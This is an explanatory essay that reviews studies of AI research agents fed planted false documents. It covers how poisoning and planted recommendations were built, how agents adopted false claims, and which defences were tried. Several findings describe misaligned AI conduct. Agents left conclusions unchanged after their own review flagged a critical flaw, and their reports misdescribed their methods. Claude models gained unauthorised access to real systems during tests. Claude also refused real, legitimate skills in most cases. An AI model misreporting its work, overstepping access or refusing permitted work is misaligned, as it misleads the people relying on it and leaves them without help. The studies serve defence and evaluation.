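The 100 tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports. For each task, a language model invented one specific false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The false conclusion described a made-up setting, supposedly added to a chemistry program in 2024, that solved the problem, improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and had been adopted by more than 92% of research groups. The researchers checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records and confirmed that every one was false.

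Each conclusion appeared as a scientific paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post, attributed to invented institutions of high, medium or low standing. Four formats and five institutions at each level allowed 60 documents per task. Of the 6,000 possible documents, 5,933 passed the researchers' filters.

The main filter was a panel of five language models, each with web search. If any of them classified a document's central claim as real, the software revised the document and checked it again. It kept only documents that all five classified as misleading. Three of the five, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, also drove the agents in the main experiment.

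The agents adopted conclusions from documents that their own models had identified as false, so being able to judge a document evidently did not determine how an agent used it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro flagged every document in the collection when asked to check it, but when asked to research the topic, it endorsed the false conclusion in at least 60% of its reports under the standard settings.

Passing the filter doesn't show that these models are good at judging documents in general, because a model that flagged every document, true or false, would also have passed. A verifier also has an easier job than a research agent. It answers one question about one document, while a research agent reads many pages to answer a different question and may never check whether a particular page is true.

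### Selecting a document

The agents ran on two open-source frameworks, ByteDance's DeerFlow and the academic WebThinker. Under the standard settings, up to three false documents could appear in an agent's search results, all written as papers from prestigious institutions. No agent adopted a false conclusion without retrieving one of these documents, so:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document × share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion

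| Model | Framework | Retrieved a false document | Adopted it once retrieved | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 68% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51% | 50% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 81% | 76% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76% | 55% |

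Intern-S1-Pro did much better on WebThinker than on DeerFlow, mostly because it retrieved fewer of the false documents. WebThinker splits a question into narrower searches, and the search terms probably happened to miss some of those documents. They would miss good documents just as easily.

A document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Adoption averaged 66.2% when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last.

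The publisher's name had more effect. Adoption averaged 61.0% for institutions of high standing, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low, although the researchers had told the generating model to write equally well for all three. The agents responded to an impressive name much as an analyst would respond to a good record, but none of the institutions existed, so none had a record. An officer using the Admiralty code would have given each an F, meaning that its reliability could not be judged.

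Format mattered even more. Papers persuaded the agents in 61.0% of cases, blogs in 53.0%, news articles in 44.0% and social media posts in 37.5%. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the papers described methods and sample sizes that the posts left out, but a forger can supply those details too. An agent that applied GRADE's starting levels to anything that looked like a randomised trial would initially rate a fake one as high certainty.

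Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, showed a similar pattern for format and a much stronger one for standing. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the institution had high standing and in 8% when the institution had low standing. Because the researchers had no access to its search results, they supplied the documents as local files. An agent might reasonably trust a user's own files more than a random web page, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

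*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures the related risk that a search agent will recommend something because someone has planted content for it to find. The study tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, using several kinds of manipulation. The models endorsed the planted recommendation in 13.4% of cases on average, from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates may be lower than those of Zhu and colleagues because the agents had to choose a product or service unfamiliar to their models over familiar ones.

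A model can endorse few planted recommendations without being good at judging sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated, and answered from the rest. But GPT-5.4-mini, which endorsed only 0.8% of the planted recommendations, averaged 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. Relying on training protects a model from false pages, but it also prevents the model from learning from accurate pages.

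### Taking notes and summarising

Once an agent has selected a page, it condenses it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often models broaden a study's conclusions when they summarise it. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles, and looked for three changes. In the hypothetical drug case, they would look like this:

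| Change | In the abstract | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| From particular patients to a whole category | 20% of treated patients were admitted, against 33% of controls | Treated patients have fewer admissions |
| From past to present | The drug reduced admissions | The drug reduces admissions |
| From description to advice | Treated patients had fewer admissions | Doctors should prescribe the drug |

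Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries that experts had written for doctors.

Asking language models for accuracy made them broaden conclusions more often when summarising medical abstracts. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. That number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also broadened more conclusions with that prompt. Perhaps the prompt led the models to get facts such as the drug and the outcome right while still leaving out who was studied. Setting the models'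 temperature, which controls randomness, to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date. Kwon's tests of compressed notes suggest that somewhat newer models still have the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. "The drug reduces admissions" might be a fair summary of a trial with 12,000 patients, though not of one with 120.

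Condensing can also remove false claims. When the false documents appeared in the first search, WebThinker adopted their conclusion in 27.7% of reports and DeerFlow in 53.3%. DeerFlow passes the documents it retrieves to the model that writes the report, while WebThinker compresses each page into a memory and then drafts and edits the report section by section. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of the misleading evidence is lost in these steps. WebThinker doesn't remove it reliably, though. In the logs they inspected, agents running DeepSeek-V4 Pro recalled false evidence from early searches and used it much later in the report.

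### Writing the synthesis

Timing had a larger effect than standing or format. Adoption averaged 40.5% when false documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear only in later searches, and 85.5% when the researchers added them to the last set of results, just before the agent began its synthesis.

A claim the agent finds late goes almost straight into the report, whereas anything it reads after finding an early claim could contradict that claim. If agents clung to their first impressions, we would expect the opposite pattern. Even so, about two in five of the early false conclusions reached the final report. The result suggests that an agent should check claims again when it starts to write. If it checks them only as pages arrive and is hurrying to finish, it could miss the late claims, which are the most likely to be adopted.

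Adding more false documents made little difference on the open frameworks, where adoption averaged 54.7% with one document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. But in Gemini Deep Research, adoption doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three. In a test of Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that endorsement rose sharply when more sources seemed to agree independently, but hardly changed when the same source appeared several times. Ignoring copies is correct, but the seemingly independent sources were no better evidence, because they had the same author.

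This differs from the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which printing a table twice changed models' answers. Those models had to choose between two answers without reasoning or searching, so an agent may be less easily swayed by plain repetition, but it still has trouble with repetition that is harder to recognize.

Agents can also disregard doubts they have written down themselves. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each task described what earlier work had found and what remained unexplained, but left out the paper's answer. The agent had to plan a study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review it. Another AI agent then checked the code, data, logs and report from each of the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

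The most common failure, in 660 runs (82.5%), was reporting a conclusion unchanged after the agent's own review had found a critical flaw. One agent compared ways of forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. Its abstract opened by reporting that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything and explained less than 8% of the variation in demand. The agent noticed this and wrote in its review that the comparison was probably broken and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simpler comparison, but it left the abstract as it was.

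In many other runs, the evidence against a claim was in the agent's own files. In 72.1% of runs, the report described a method that differed from what the code did, and in 77.5% it drew a conclusion that the method didn't support. Stronger models invented fewer results (between 3 and 36 cases per 100 runs, depending on the system), but all eight systems made unsupported claims at nearly the same rate. Fei and colleagues argue that better models alone are unlikely to fix this, because the agents can already compare a report with the files behind it but nothing requires them to.

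The 82.5% is the share of runs in which this happened at least once, so it doesn't show what share of the flaws the agents ignored. The judging agent agreed well with human experts on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75), but that figure covers all 45 kinds of failure together, and the researchers are less confident about the group that includes this one. A reviewer asked to criticise a study can also nearly always find something to call critical, so although the heating example is clear, some of the other 659 runs may be less so.

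An unrevised conclusion does more damage when another agent builds on it. If the heating report's abstract went into a shared memory, the next agent would find "22.4% better" and might never read the review section. The analysts of Iraq's weapons made the same mistake when they based new judgements on earlier ones without restating the doubts about them.

### Acting on a claim

When an agent acts on a claim, no reader has the chance to question it first. Chen and colleagues tested this step using "skills", add-ons that let an AI assistant do new kinds of tasks. They asked two models which skill to install for each of ten high-stakes jobs, with search results that included planted recommendations for skills that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake skill and wrote the exact installation command in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. On a wider set of 18 cases,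 GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fake skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

GPT-5.4-mini had been one of the most resistant models on ordinary questions. If it resisted there by relying on its training, that would explain why it was less resistant on questions about these new products, which its training probably barely covered. A designer who had tested it only on familiar subjects would have badly underestimated the risk.

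When the search results were genuine, Claude still dismissed the OpenClaw assistant or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten cases, and it gave a useful answer in none. The false dismissals stopped when the researchers changed four of the jobs so that the skill would only read information, for example listing flight prices instead of booking flights. Demanding more evidence for a riskier action is sensible, but Claude could have been cautious about acting without rejecting something real.

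An unchecked claim can also come from a source that an agent has good reason to trust. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models were online, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one test, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model's fictional target company had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that website.

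A reliability letter would not have helped here, since the people running a test would deserve an A or a B. A credibility number might have helped, because finding a live website conflicts with having no internet access. But a good simulation could include websites, so the conflict was a reason to stop and ask, not proof that the instructions were wrong.

### Telling agents to check

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first instructed the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified, leave out or qualify weakly supported claims, and match its confidence to the evidence. The second used another agent to check the finished report. This agent searched for evidence on each important claim, kept the claim if it found support, corrected it if it found a contradiction, and otherwise qualified or removed it.

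| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Agent that checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences, the instruction and the checking agent, helped every model, but even in the best result about one report in seven endorsed a false conclusion. Using both worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports endorsed a false conclusion when both were used, compared with 57% for the instruction alone and 58% for the checking agent alone.

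The checking agent searched the same collection of documents as the first agent, so it could find the false document again and count it as support. Barring the checker from sources the report already cites would not be enough here, because up to three false documents supported each conclusion and the report might have cited only one. The checker would do better to look for evidence that should exist if the claim were true. For the invented chemistry setting, that would be the program's own manual.

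Chen and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt on three of the most easily misled models. It reduced endorsement of planted products from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Asking a model to review its own answer looks less promising. When models endorsed a planted product, they rated the credibility of their answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that didn't know about the manipulation rated the same answers at 0.30.

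These rates don't measure how often the defences make an agent reject true findings. An agent that dropped every surprising finding would have an adoption rate near zero and would be useless for research. To measure wrongful rejections, researchers would also have to plant true but unfamiliar documents and count how many the defended agents reject.

### Four failures, and which of them a grade could prevent

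The mistakes in these studies fall into four types, which need different remedies.

| Failure | In the drug case |
|---|---|
| Misjudging the source | The agent trusts a trial report because the institute behind it has an impressive name |
| Counting repeats as confirmation | The agent treats the press release and news articles as further evidence |
| Losing the qualification | The agent notes that the drug cuts admissions by 40% and leaves out the interval |
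| Judging correctly but not acting on it | The agent writes that the evidence is one small trial, then recommends the drug anyway |

A grade can keep an agent from misjudging a source if the grade is based on the source's track record. Software that checked each institution against a list of known publishers would have given all the invented ones an F, and a rule against basing conclusions on F sources alone would have blocked the false conclusions. The same rule would also block much of the good material on the web, since most pages have no track record either. If the agent grades a document by its appearance, the grade will probably make matters worse, because the false papers from prestigious-sounding institutes would get the best grades.

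Grades prevent double counting only when the grader can see that the sources share an origin, as with the press release and news articles about the drug. The planted documents named different institutions, so an agent that looked for copying would have found little. It might then have rated the false conclusion 1 ("confirmed") under the Admiralty code. That false grade is more dangerous than no grade because it would give the agent less reason to check the conclusion in later steps.

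Grades are best suited to preventing lost qualifications, because a short label is easier to carry forward than a sentence of caveats. Models in Kwon's tests still dropped many labels, so ordinary software should copy the grade from step to step instead of leaving it to the model. The label also has to contain the right information, and "C3" omits the size of the trial and the interval. The agent must assign the grade while it still has the source, because models that graded clinical claims alone did no better than chance.

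A grade alone can't prevent the last failure, because the agent can ignore a grade as it can any other judgement. The agent in the heating study had already given its main finding the worst possible review, and it ignored that review. If an agent heeds its grades half the time, even perfect grades will prevent only half of the mistakes they identify.

The planted documents are a slightly different case, because the models could recognise them as false but nothing in an ordinary run prompted them to check. Requiring a grade for every claim that the conclusion depends on would at least make them check, much as the instruction to verify did, and that instruction lowered adoption for all three models. The agents studied by Fei and colleagues had already checked and recorded a verdict. For them, the researchers suggest that the surrounding system refuse the report until the agent changes either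 the result or the claim. Software can enforce this using only the agent's own written verdict. However, it gives the agent an incentive to write milder reviews in order to finish, so the verdict should come from a reviewer that gains nothing by passing the report.
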